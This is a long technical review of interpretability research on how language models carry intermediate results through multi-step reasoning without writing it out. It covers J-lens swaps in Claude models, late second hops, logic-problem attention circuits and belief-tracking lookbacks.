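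Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the answer changed to "6". With a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". A similar swap changed a planned rhyme.

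The researchers then ran the test on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate result. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

A swap might change the answer without going through the second step. The vector for "spider" could contain a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of the vector for "6", so that swapping in "ant" would change the answer directly. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a related possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of commentaries that Anthropic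 invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might work out in parallel that the topic is related to France and that the answer is a capital city, then add the two together to get "Paris". Replacing "France" with "China" would then change the answer by changing the general theme, without any step that takes in a country and returns its capital.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping an intermediate result changes the answer only because the swap also moves a hidden piece of the answer. They swapped the answers directly, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If the intermediate swap only moved a hidden piece of the answer, both kinds should work at the same depth, but intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. Nanda thinks this also counts against the explanation that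 the swaps change a theme shared by the intermediate result and the answer, since swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should then be about equally effective at any given layer.

A third experiment asked how much of the intermediate result's influence runs through the J-space. For each of 90 two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the intermediate result without using the lens. They averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space component typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. They swapped each part separately:

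| What they exchanged | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

The last row is the most informative because holding the J-space fixed removed most of the remaining effect. That effect had presumably come from later layers working out the new concept and writing it into the J-space. If the second step read the intermediate result from the rest of the activation, holding the J-space fixed would have made little difference. The large part of the activation outside the J-space may still matter to the first step or to other tasks.

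### A chain with two intermediate results

Arithmetic gives a longer chain, with numbers that are less likely to share a theme. Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 reaches the top of the ranking at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

To check this order without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues edited the activations at a single layer. They took the average activation over prompts in which the first intermediate result was some other number, subtracted the average for 21, and added the difference. This changed the answer to the one the other number would give when they did it at around layer 71, but had no effect at lower or higher layers. The same edit to 42 worked at around layer 79, and the edit to 49 worked only in the last few layers. Changing 21 therefore no longer affects the answer by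 the time 42 is in place, as one would expect if the second step had already used 21.

They also made swaps in Sonnet 4.5, where the same sum produced the same sequence. When they replaced 42 with 63, the model's first choice became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The model therefore uses 63 differently depending on which intermediate result it replaces. If the swap merely pushed the model towards numbers associated with 63, the model should have favoured the same answer both times.

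The model can also pass on the operation itself. A concept that the lens decodes as "doubled" appeared alongside 21, and swapping it for "tripled" also produced 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space and only its result enters.

### One result for many operations

If intermediate results share a common form, the same edit should work whatever the second step is. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that apply different operations to the same thing, such as asking for the capital, language and continent of France. They made the same edit in each, replacing "France" with "China", and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the questions all use one shared representation, because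 editing one of several copies could have changed only one answer.

The experiment shows that one direction is enough to redirect several operations, but it doesn't establish that they all use a single shared copy. A J-lens vector is an average over many contexts, so if several copies all made the model more likely to say "France", the vector could include part of each.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four operations for each category and 12 swaps for each operation. The answer followed the swap in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. The successes at normal strength came from 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. These results support a common form well for countries, but much less for the other categories.

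The best predictor of a swap's success was how strongly the original concept registered in the lens before the edit. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it in directions that differ from the vectors for "three" or "four". Many failed swaps moved the new answer up the ranking but not to the top, so some probably failed because the edit was too weak.

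The model's weights provide another kind of evidence. From about layer 38 to layer 92, where the lens readouts carry abstract content, MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but barely amplified the directions that individual neurons write. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in these layers that best copy J-lens vectors from one token position to another. When they ablated these heads, 67 per cent of the top 25 readout tokens remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when they ablated the same number of random heads. The model's predicted next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

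These heads could carry an intermediate result from "Dallas" to the end of the question, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test two-hop recall after ablating them. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, raise another difficulty in their commentary. The lens selects directions by their effect on later output, so one would expect it to find directions with unusually wide influence, even if each has that influence through its own mechanism.

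### Tasks that do not use the link

Information can be in the J-space without the current task depending on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, each followed by an instruction. At the instruction's tokens, they replaced the language's name in the J-space with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

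Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often for all these tasks, so decoding alone would have suggested that the model used it in all of them. The edit left the passage itself in Spanish, so the model could presumably continue it from the text. Naming an author requires the language as an input to a further step, and for that step the model used the edited label.

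Line breaks show a second pattern, in which the information is missing from the J-space until a task requires it. Models can continue text that wraps at a fixed width, so they must track roughly how many characters a line contains. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue such a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F" without the swap and "S" with it. Numbers appeared most often on this last question, which requires the model to find the count and then do something with it. Results were similar across eleven passages.

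A model can also need a concept for one task but not for another. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 prompts that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. After they ablated the vector for "France" in the lower part of layers 38–92, the model could still name the country. But when they asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as it had before the ablation. To avoid France, the model has to identify it and then use that result to rule it out.

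### Removing the J-space

In the broadest test, Gurnee and colleagues removed most of the J-space's contents at once. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, but spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens so that they would not simply delete the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero. The model could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage essentially as well as before.

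This is strong evidence that two-hop answers depend on the J-space, but the dependence is not specific to chains of steps. The same ablation reduced performance on translation, summarising, sonnet writing and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, to well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Many trivia questions need only one fact. TriviaQA may differ from the multiple-choice questions because the model has to produce an answer instead of recognising one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

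GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, allows a more direct test of the hypothesis because the problems stay the same. The ablation harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Suppose a problem requires calculating 21, then 42, then 49. If the model answers at once, it has to pass 21 and then 42 from one step to the next inside the network. If it writes "21", the next step can start again at the bottom layer and read that number from the text, so the model needs to carry out only one step at a time. Writing therefore replaces much of the internal passing of results that the ablation disrupts.

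### What the lens misses

Between 30 and 46 per cent of the swaps on the 50 two-hop questions failed, depending on the model. A swap can fail because the model answers by a direct route, but also because the swap is too weak or the J-lens vector only roughly matches the direction that the model uses. The failure rate therefore does not measure the share of questions that the models answer by a direct route.

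The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it cannot name a concept that takes several tokens to write. When the intermediate result was photosynthesis, it could show only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues made a variant for longer words, the template lens, by averaging activations at points where a given word was about to appear. When they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change. The template lens worked about as well on two-hop questions with longer intermediate results as on those with short ones, whereas the J-lens did much worse on the longer ones. Some of the J-lens's failures therefore occur because it cannot name the intermediate result, even though the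 model passes that result on.

Below about layer 38 the J-lens shows almost nothing intelligible. Results may not yet be in a usable form there, or the lens may be unable to read them. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason to take the second possibility seriously. Let f(h) be the average of the final-layer vectors that follow an activation h. The linear map that best predicts f(h) from h, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

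W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of f equals W* exactly. The less Gaussian they are, the more the two can differ, and even W* cannot capture the nonlinear part of f. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors were larger in layers further from the output. Failing to read out an intermediate result in the lower layers is therefore weak evidence that none is there.

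However, falling short of W* is not always a fault. The tuned lens, which is also fitted as a linear predictor, went from the question to "red" without showing Mars. Nanda attributes the difference to what each method measures. Regression predicts what the model will probably be representing by the end, including conclusions it has not yet reached. The Jacobian measures what a tiny increase in a concept would make the model more likely to say, and such an increase is too small to set off further reasoning.

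Yan and colleagues also found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the influence in the average over all later positions, either because the two positions are close together or because one of them is a critical position that affects, or draws on, many others. The J-lens therefore reflects what the model is likely to say soon, and what a few important tokens contribute, more than everything it might eventually say. Building the lens from only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the most influence made it better at finding intermediate concepts.

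### Replication outside Anthropic

Nanda and two junior researchers tried to reproduce the main results in Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over 25 passages. When a foreign-language prompt or a misspelling hid a concept, they could both read the concept and change the output. On two-hop facts, swapping the intermediate result had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, as the shared-theme explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could manage were too easy because they linked closely related things, like France and Paris. The arithmetic test failed, possibly because of a mistake in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model.

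Zahedi and colleagues' edits to Gemma are a more successful independent test, since nearly all of the capitals changed to match the new state or country. But all the questions were about capitals, and an edit that made the activation relate to California in general might also produce "Sacramento". That explanation is hardest to apply to the Claude result in which 63 led to 70 or 133 depending on what it replaced, but the attempt in Qwen failed on arithmetic. Nanda is still persuaded that models store intermediate results in some common space, which the J-lens captures approximately.

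His reasoning also implies that the lens will miss some links. A shared direction is useful when many parts of the model write a concept and many others read it. If only one circuit reads what another produces, the two can use any direction, which may not show up as a word. Even where the lens reveals what passes between two steps, it reveals little about the parts that carry out either step. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the computation outside the J-space divides into self-contained modules with specific functions, and they do not know what causes a result to enter the J-space.

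## Depth: the order of steps and the room for them

A result in the residual stream is available to higher layers but not to lower ones. If each step has its own circuit at a fixed depth, the first step must finish before the circuit for the second step has run.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the parts that lead from Texas to Austin are in layers 12 to 18. If Texas appears at "Dallas" by layer 9, an attention head can carry it to the end of the question by layer 11, and it then passes through every layer that holds the second fact. If Texas appears only at layer 16 and reaches the end of the question at layer 19, thirteen layers remain, but none of them can turn it into Austin. The model would then fail on the Dallas question, even though it correctly completes "Dallas is in the state of" and "The capital of Texas is". It can complete the latter because the prompt contains the word "Texas",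 which is available from the bottom layer.

A direct route has no such deadline, so if a model has both facts but still fails in this way, that would be evidence that it relies on the sequential route.

### Hopping too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for these failures in six open models. They generated 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate result is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly when the song or the words "of the performer" were effectively missing. They then compared questions that a model got right with questions that it got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. Each group had about 170 to 660 questions per model.

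To read an activation, they used Patchscopes. They pasted the activation into a placeholder in a different prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and let the model continue. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted Lennon as decodable. On the questions that models got right, the intermediate answer (here, Lennon) was decodable at the position of "Imagine" in 46 to 75 per cent of cases, and the final answer (Yoko Ono) was decodable at the last token in 71 to 86 per cent. In all six models, the intermediate answer appeared at a lower layer on average than the final answer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the averages were 8.9 and 13.5.

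This evidence is fairly weak because it is only about order. Lennon could sometimes be decoded at the last token too, but in three of the six models he appeared there later, on average, than Yoko Ono. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they may not be comparable, but they fit the finding in Gemma that the state's name at the last token had little influence on the capital.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention called back-patching. Biran and colleagues recorded the activation at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and wrote the activation into a lower layer at the same position. In the example above, this would copy the representation of Texas that arrived at layer 19 into layer 10, so that it could pass through layers 12 to 18. The edit adds no information from outside the model's own run. The table gives the layer at which the intermediate result first became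 decodable and the share of wrong answers that back-patching could correct.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate result appears, right answers | Intermediate result appears, wrong answers | Repaired at first-hop token | Repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
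| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Biran and colleagues conclude that many failures happen because the second hop begins in layers that no longer hold the necessary fact. To answer a two-hop question correctly, a model needs later layers that can do what the earlier ones do.

However, the repair rates are generous, because a repair counted if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations. Where Yoko Ono was already the model's second choice, one of those edits might have moved it to first without supplying a missing step. The pattern of successes is more convincing. In Llama 2 13B, patching at the last token worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as it should if the activation needed another pass through the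 layers that hold facts.

A late intermediate result explains the failures less consistently. In Llama 3 8B, that result appeared three layers later when the model failed, but in two of the other models it appeared slightly earlier. The models also don't seem to be short of layers. In the 80-layer model, Lennon appeared at around layer 29 even when the model failed, which left about 50 layers for the second hop. If depth was the problem there, the upper layers must have lacked the fact or the means to retrieve it.

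### Four stages for a single hop

One reason that two hops may not fit is that a single hop takes up much of the network. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, traced which neurons raise the score of the right answer in Llama 2 7B, using 889 one-hop prompts such as "Mozart's mother is". They counted each dimension of an attention head's output as a neuron, alongside the usual MLP neurons, and found four stages:

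1. At "Mozart", MLP neurons enrich the activation with information about him.
2. Attention neurons at the same position extract his attributes.
3. At "mother" and at the last token, MLP neurons in higher layers enrich what has arrived there.
4. Attention and MLP neurons at those positions extract the answer, "Maria".

The division follows from the order of the words. "Mozart" comes before "mother", so the activation at "Mozart" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father". The lower layers can only collect attributes, including the names of both parents, and the choice between them has to come later. Yu and colleagues place the knowledge for the first two stages mostly in layers 7 to 20 and the knowledge for the last two in layers 20 to 31, so a complete second hop would have to start again at around layer 7.

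On 568 two-hop questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model gave the right answer (here, "Leopold") in 52.3 per cent of cases. In 42.4 per cent it stopped at the intermediate result (here, "Maria"), and in 5.3 per cent it skipped a step (here, naming Mozart's own spouse). When it stopped at the intermediate result, information about Maria moved from "mother" to the last token at around layer 28, which left only layers 28 to 31 to find her spouse. Those layers raised the score of "Leopold", but the information about Maria raised the score of "Maria" by more.

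This partly supports Biran and colleagues, but changes the explanation. The upper layers do hold some of what the second hop needs, but the hop fails because it starts late and has to compete with an intermediate result that is already a plausible next word.

Yu and colleagues' remedy was to let a lower layer attend to higher ones. After an ordinary run, their added component computes

B = softmax((hₛ W_Q)(hₜ W_K)ᵀ / √d) hₜ W_V W_O

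where hₛ is the activation at the lower layer, hₜ contains the activations from higher layers at all the available positions, d is a scaling dimension, and the four W matrices are learned. The model adds B to the lower layer's input and runs again from there. Back-patching requires an experimenter to choose the layers, whereas this component learns which activations to bring back. On the Mozart question, it learned to bring the activations at "mother" from layers 27 to 30 down to layer 6 at the last token.

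The component raised the accuracy of a one-layer transformer, trained from scratch to add two or three numbers, from 83.8 to 93.8 per cent, slightly above the 92.5 per cent of a two-layer one. Yu and colleagues also added it at layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained only the new parameters. On Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 11.5 to 47.8 per cent in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8 to 40.1 per cent in Mistral 7B.

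The models with the new component were also trained on the task, and the original models were not, so those gains combine the effects of both changes. Comparing layers is more informative, because the training was the same at each one. Yu and colleagues trained the component at each layer of the original Llama 7B on sums of three numbers. Accuracy peaked at 93.2 per cent at layer 6 and then declined steadily as they moved the component higher, which left fewer layers to run again. We would expect this decline if the model needs those layers for the second step.

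### Why an edited fact may not reach the answer

If facts have to be available at several depths, changing a fact at one depth should leave the model inconsistent. Researchers can test this with knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, without retraining the whole model. ROME, a well-known editing method, changes the weights of an MLP chosen for its role in recalling single facts. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly answered 61.5 per cent of questions that asked for the new fact directly, but only 12.5 per cent of questions that used it in a chain of two to four hops. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, where they look for the cause in the model's circuits.

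They analysed 100 two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They scored each connection between parts of the model by taking the difference between its activation on the question and on a version about a different subject, then multiplying it by the gradient of the output, averaged along a path between the two. The highest-scoring connections formed the circuit. The important components were concentrated in three places: MLPs in layers 0 to 10, where earlier work had located the recall of single facts; MLPs around layers 17 to 22; and both MLPs and attention heads in layers 29 to 35.

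Zhao and colleagues then compared the circuit for one two-hop question, from the game *Crysis 2* to its developer Crytek to the language English, with the circuit for the single hop from Crytek to English. The two-hop circuit had many extra parts in the middle and upper layers. An editing method that looks for a fact by tracing the single hop would miss all of these. They also restored individual attention heads over 100 cases. The heads that mainly brought back the intermediate result tended to be in lower layers than those that mainly brought back the answer, though many heads contributed to both.

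Zhao and colleagues describe a ROME-type edit as changing where the model stores a fact without changing how it routes the fact into later reasoning. Storing the same fact in more than one layer would have a similar effect. If someone changes the capital of Texas to Houston in layer 8, "The capital of Texas is" now leads to "Houston", because "Texas" passes through layer 8. On the Dallas question, Texas first appears at layer 9 or above, so the model would retrieve Austin from an unedited copy in a higher layer. This explanation applies when the edited fact is the second or a later hop. The scores above group the questions by number of hops, not by the edited fact's position, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations.

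Zhao and colleagues' own method finds the circuit for a multi-hop question and trains small additions to the weights inside it. In GPT-2 XL it reached 49.0 per cent on multi-hop questions, against 25.6 per cent for the same kind of training without the restriction to a circuit. It has an advantage over ROME because it uses a multi-hop prompt to decide what to change. In GPT-J, the larger model in the main comparison at 6 billion parameters, it reached 59.3 per cent, against 56.3 per cent for CaKE, which fine-tunes the model on invented multi-hop examples that use the new fact. In that model, training on such examples therefore worked nearly as well as finding the right parts to edit.

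### How training builds a chain

The same may be true of ordinary training. A model trained on "The capital of Texas is Austin" can reduce its error by storing the fact at any depth where the word "Texas" is available, including the lower layers. Training pushes the model to also store the fact in higher layers only if some of the text implies Texas and Austin follows. If a fact never appears as a second hop in training, the model might recall it when asked directly but fail to use it as the second step in a chain.

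Experiments on small networks fit this account. Pan and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers*, trained transformers from scratch on symbolic facts and on conclusions that combine those facts. The networks first memorised the conclusions. Much later, they began to answer combinations they had not seen, as a circuit that composes facts gradually replaced the memorising one. This delayed jump in performance is called grokking. It happened faster with a higher ratio of conclusions to single facts in the training data, which makes memorising every conclusion less efficient than learning to compose. Later work found that this ratio is often too low in ordinary text for grokking to occur, although adding synthetic conclusions can raise it.

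Ye and colleagues (2025), also covered in the survey, found a further stage. Their networks first learned to handle new combinations of the kind seen in training, then more slowly learned to handle combinations of a different kind. Even then, the second hop remained a bottleneck. If networks stored each fact once and could retrieve it at any depth, there would be no obvious reason for the second hop to be harder than the first.

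Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of data needed to learn k-hop chains grows exponentially with k. If each extra hop multiplied that amount by five, four hops would need 125 times as much data as one. Teaching shorter chains before longer ones considerably reduced the data needed.

A related difference appears when much larger models are fine-tuned. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them, but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. A model has probably seen the natural fact in many contexts, and may store it at several depths. If that is the reason, combinations should work best when the natural fact is needed for the second step.

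Models also struggle when the prompt supplies the facts, so storage cannot be the whole difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. When the prompt also contained background text, no model reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Without that text, every model scored at least 99.1 per cent on a one-hop version, and the largest transformers reached about 50 per cent on the two-hop version. A model could reach 50 per cent, however, by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. Models thus learn two-step reasoning late, even when they don't have to retrieve either fact from their weights.

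### How many steps models manage without writing

Larger models do learn it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" The questions link facts that seldom occur together, which makes memorised answers unlikely, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the single hops correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning, so missing facts can explain few of its errors when it had to answer immediately.

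GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions. More recent models did better, especially when the prompt ended with filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

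On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini scores may be too high, because Google does not let users switch off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged it in the prompt, marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the scores.

If Gemini 3 Pro joins two facts successfully 60 per cent of the time, and each join is independent, it should answer 36 per cent of three-hop questions and 22 per cent of four-hop ones. Its three-hop score, 34 per cent, is close to that prediction, but its four-hop score is far below. This rough calculation suggests that the model may run out of room for steps at the fourth hop, although the longer questions also draw on a different mix of facts.

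Greenblatt's questions about sums separate the effect of the number of facts from the effect of the number of sequential steps. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 per cent when adding two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. It could look up both numbers at the same time. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its score fell to 7.3 per cent. The two sets of questions are not perfectly matched, because the second did not use atomic numbers as starting facts, but a drop this large is probably due to the extra step, which cannot begin until the model has the sum.

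The effect of filler is harder to explain by depth. Filler tokens give the model more positions to work in, but they pass through the same layers as any other token, and a result at layer 20 of one token can still reach only layer 21 and above at the next. Filler still nearly doubled Gemini's three-hop score, so some failures must have a cause other than too few layers. The extra positions might let the model retrieve a fact in several places at once, making it more likely that one copy is ready in time for the next step.

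Depth alone does not explain why Opus 4.5 is limited to a few hops. When Greenblatt put lookup tables for every hop in the prompt and repeated the problem, the model answered all the three-hop questions and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones correctly. Its layers can therefore perform four dependent lookups. Recalling each fact from the weights, at a layer where the previous result is already available, seems to be harder.

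These models are now about a year old. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. That comparison is about problems in general, not chains of recalled facts. But two-hop scores had already risen from under 10 per cent in GPT-4 to 60 per cent in Gemini 3 Pro, so current models can probably manage longer chains than the ones Greenblatt measured.

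## Reasoning from facts and rules given in the prompt

When the prompt supplies the facts, a model does not have to recall them from its weights. If it reads "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin", both facts are available at the tokens that state them, from the lower layers up. Attention can retrieve either fact in almost any layer, so the second step no longer fails just because the layers that store its fact have already run.

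When the facts are in the prompt, the difficulty is finding the right one among the others. An attention head does this by matching information at one position against information at earlier positions. The steps are therefore linked across positions as well as layers. One head brings a result to a position, and a head in a higher layer uses that result to select the next position to read. If the question comes after the facts, the model's computation at the facts' positions cannot depend on it.

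### A logic problem in Mistral and Gemma

In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for separate circuits for each reasoning step in the pretrained models Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. In a typical problem, the rules are "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T". The facts are that P is true, Q is false and S is true, and the model must determine the truth value of R. Given a few worked examples, the models answer with a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "P is true".

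The researchers studied how a model chooses the first letter of that proof. To write "P" rather than "Q" or "S", the model has to find the rule about R, find the facts relevant to it, and pick the one that determines the answer, all before writing anything. On problems with "or", Mistral-7B got about 70 per cent of proofs right and Gemma-2-9B about 83 per cent.

If the question asks about T instead of R, the correct first letter changes from P to S. Hong and colleagues patched activations from the T question into a run on the R question and measured how far the model's preference moved from P to S. Apart from the one in the lowest layer, the MLPs had little effect. A few attention heads had a large one, and they fell into four families. In Gemma-2-9B these were:

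1. *Rule-locating heads* (layers 19 to 23). At the letter in the question, they attend to the rule that ends in that letter. The main one puts over 85 per cent of its attention there.
2. *Rule-moving heads* (layers 20 to 24). At the last token of the prompt, a colon, they attend to the letter in the question and bring forward what the first family left there.
3. *Fact-processing heads* (layers 24 to 26). They attend to the facts, and the main one gives the relevant fact about 60 per cent of its attention.
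4. *Decision heads* (layers 28 and 30). They attend to the letter that the answer should start with. The main one gives it about 80 per cent of its attention.

To check these roles, the researchers also patched parts of each head. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The match between query and key determines where the head attends, and a value vector carries what it copies. For the main rule-locating head, patching the query changed the model's preference, so where this head attends depends on the question. For the main rule-moving head, only patching the value had this effect, so it attends to the same place whatever the question is and copies the information there.

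Another experiment swapped the positions of the two rules. This leaves the answer the same, but keys from the swapped version should misdirect any head that searches for a rule. Patching those keys had the largest effect on the rule-locating heads. In Mistral-7B, the researchers also swapped the truth values of P and Q. Patching keys at the facts mattered for the fact-processing heads but not for the decision heads, where patching queries at the final token mattered instead. The decision heads therefore seem to depend on truth values that the fact-processing heads have already collected, as the hypothesis requires.

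To test whether these heads are sufficient, Hong and colleagues held every other attention head at its activation from the prompt with the other question. They let the circuit's heads and the MLPs run normally on the actual question. The table gives the resulting preference for the right letter as a share of the intact model's preference. A score of −1 means an equally strong preference for the other question's answer.

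| Heads free to respond | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Thirteen of Gemma-2-9B's 672 attention heads thus account for nearly all the effect of changing the question, and the circuit needs every family of heads, as expected if each step depends on the others in a chain. But the two prompts contain the same rules and facts, so the circuit explains only how the model responds to the question, and other heads could still do work that the problem requires whatever the question is. The families are also not fully separate. In Mistral-7B, one head in layer 14 locates the rule when it operates at the letter in the question and processes facts at the final token.

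Gemma-2-27B also had to handle rules with "and". Its main circuit contained the same four families of heads, plus others that attend to the words "and" and "or" and affect the answer when the word changes. Some of its fact-processing heads bypassed the decision heads and acted on the output, so its circuit was more parallel. The researchers studied this model less thoroughly because of the computation it required. They tested Gemma-2-9B only on "or", so the extra heads may be due to the harder task rather than the model's size.

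A much smaller network solved the problem without such a clear division. Hong and colleagues trained transformers with three attention layers on this task alone, and the models reached 100 per cent accuracy. When the question was about the rule with one premise, the answer could already be decoded at the position of the question's letter after layer 2, and layer 3 only passed it on. When the question was about the rule with two premises, the first two layers built a partial answer that layer 3 corrected. A single direction in the activations switched layer 3 between these two modes. Four stages that each depend on the previous one's output need at least four layers, so this network had to merge some of them.

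Larger models do not always go through the steps either. Pan and colleagues describe work by Guo and colleagues (2025) in which pretrained models guessed among plausible answers when the prompt contained distracting facts. The models retrieved the intermediate entity and used it to find the answer only after fine-tuning.

### Pointers to earlier text

In a story about several people, a model also has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues studied this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), using stories about two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Their main experiments used 80 examples that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model, answered correctly.

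Researchers found a mechanism they call a lookback, in which the model copies the same piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later position in the text. An attention head at that position matches the pointer to the address and fetches the payload.

In these stories the reference information is order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer come first in their categories, and Carla, the cup and coffee come second. The model then finds the answer with two lookbacks:

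- The token "coffee" holds the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink". The question about Carla and the cup puts a matching pointer at the final token, which fetches "second drink".
- "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches another address at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word "coffee".

The intermediate result here is a place in an order, and unlike Texas it has no name, so the J-lens could easily miss it.

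The best evidence that the model holds a pointer to the drink before it holds the word itself comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote a second version of each story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that Carla came first and filled the cup with tea. They then copied the activation at the final token from this version into the original run. Between layers 34 and 52, this changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. But beer is the first drink in the original story, so this is the expected answer if the copied activation carried the pointer "first drink". Above layer 56 the answer became "tea", so by then the activation held the word itself.

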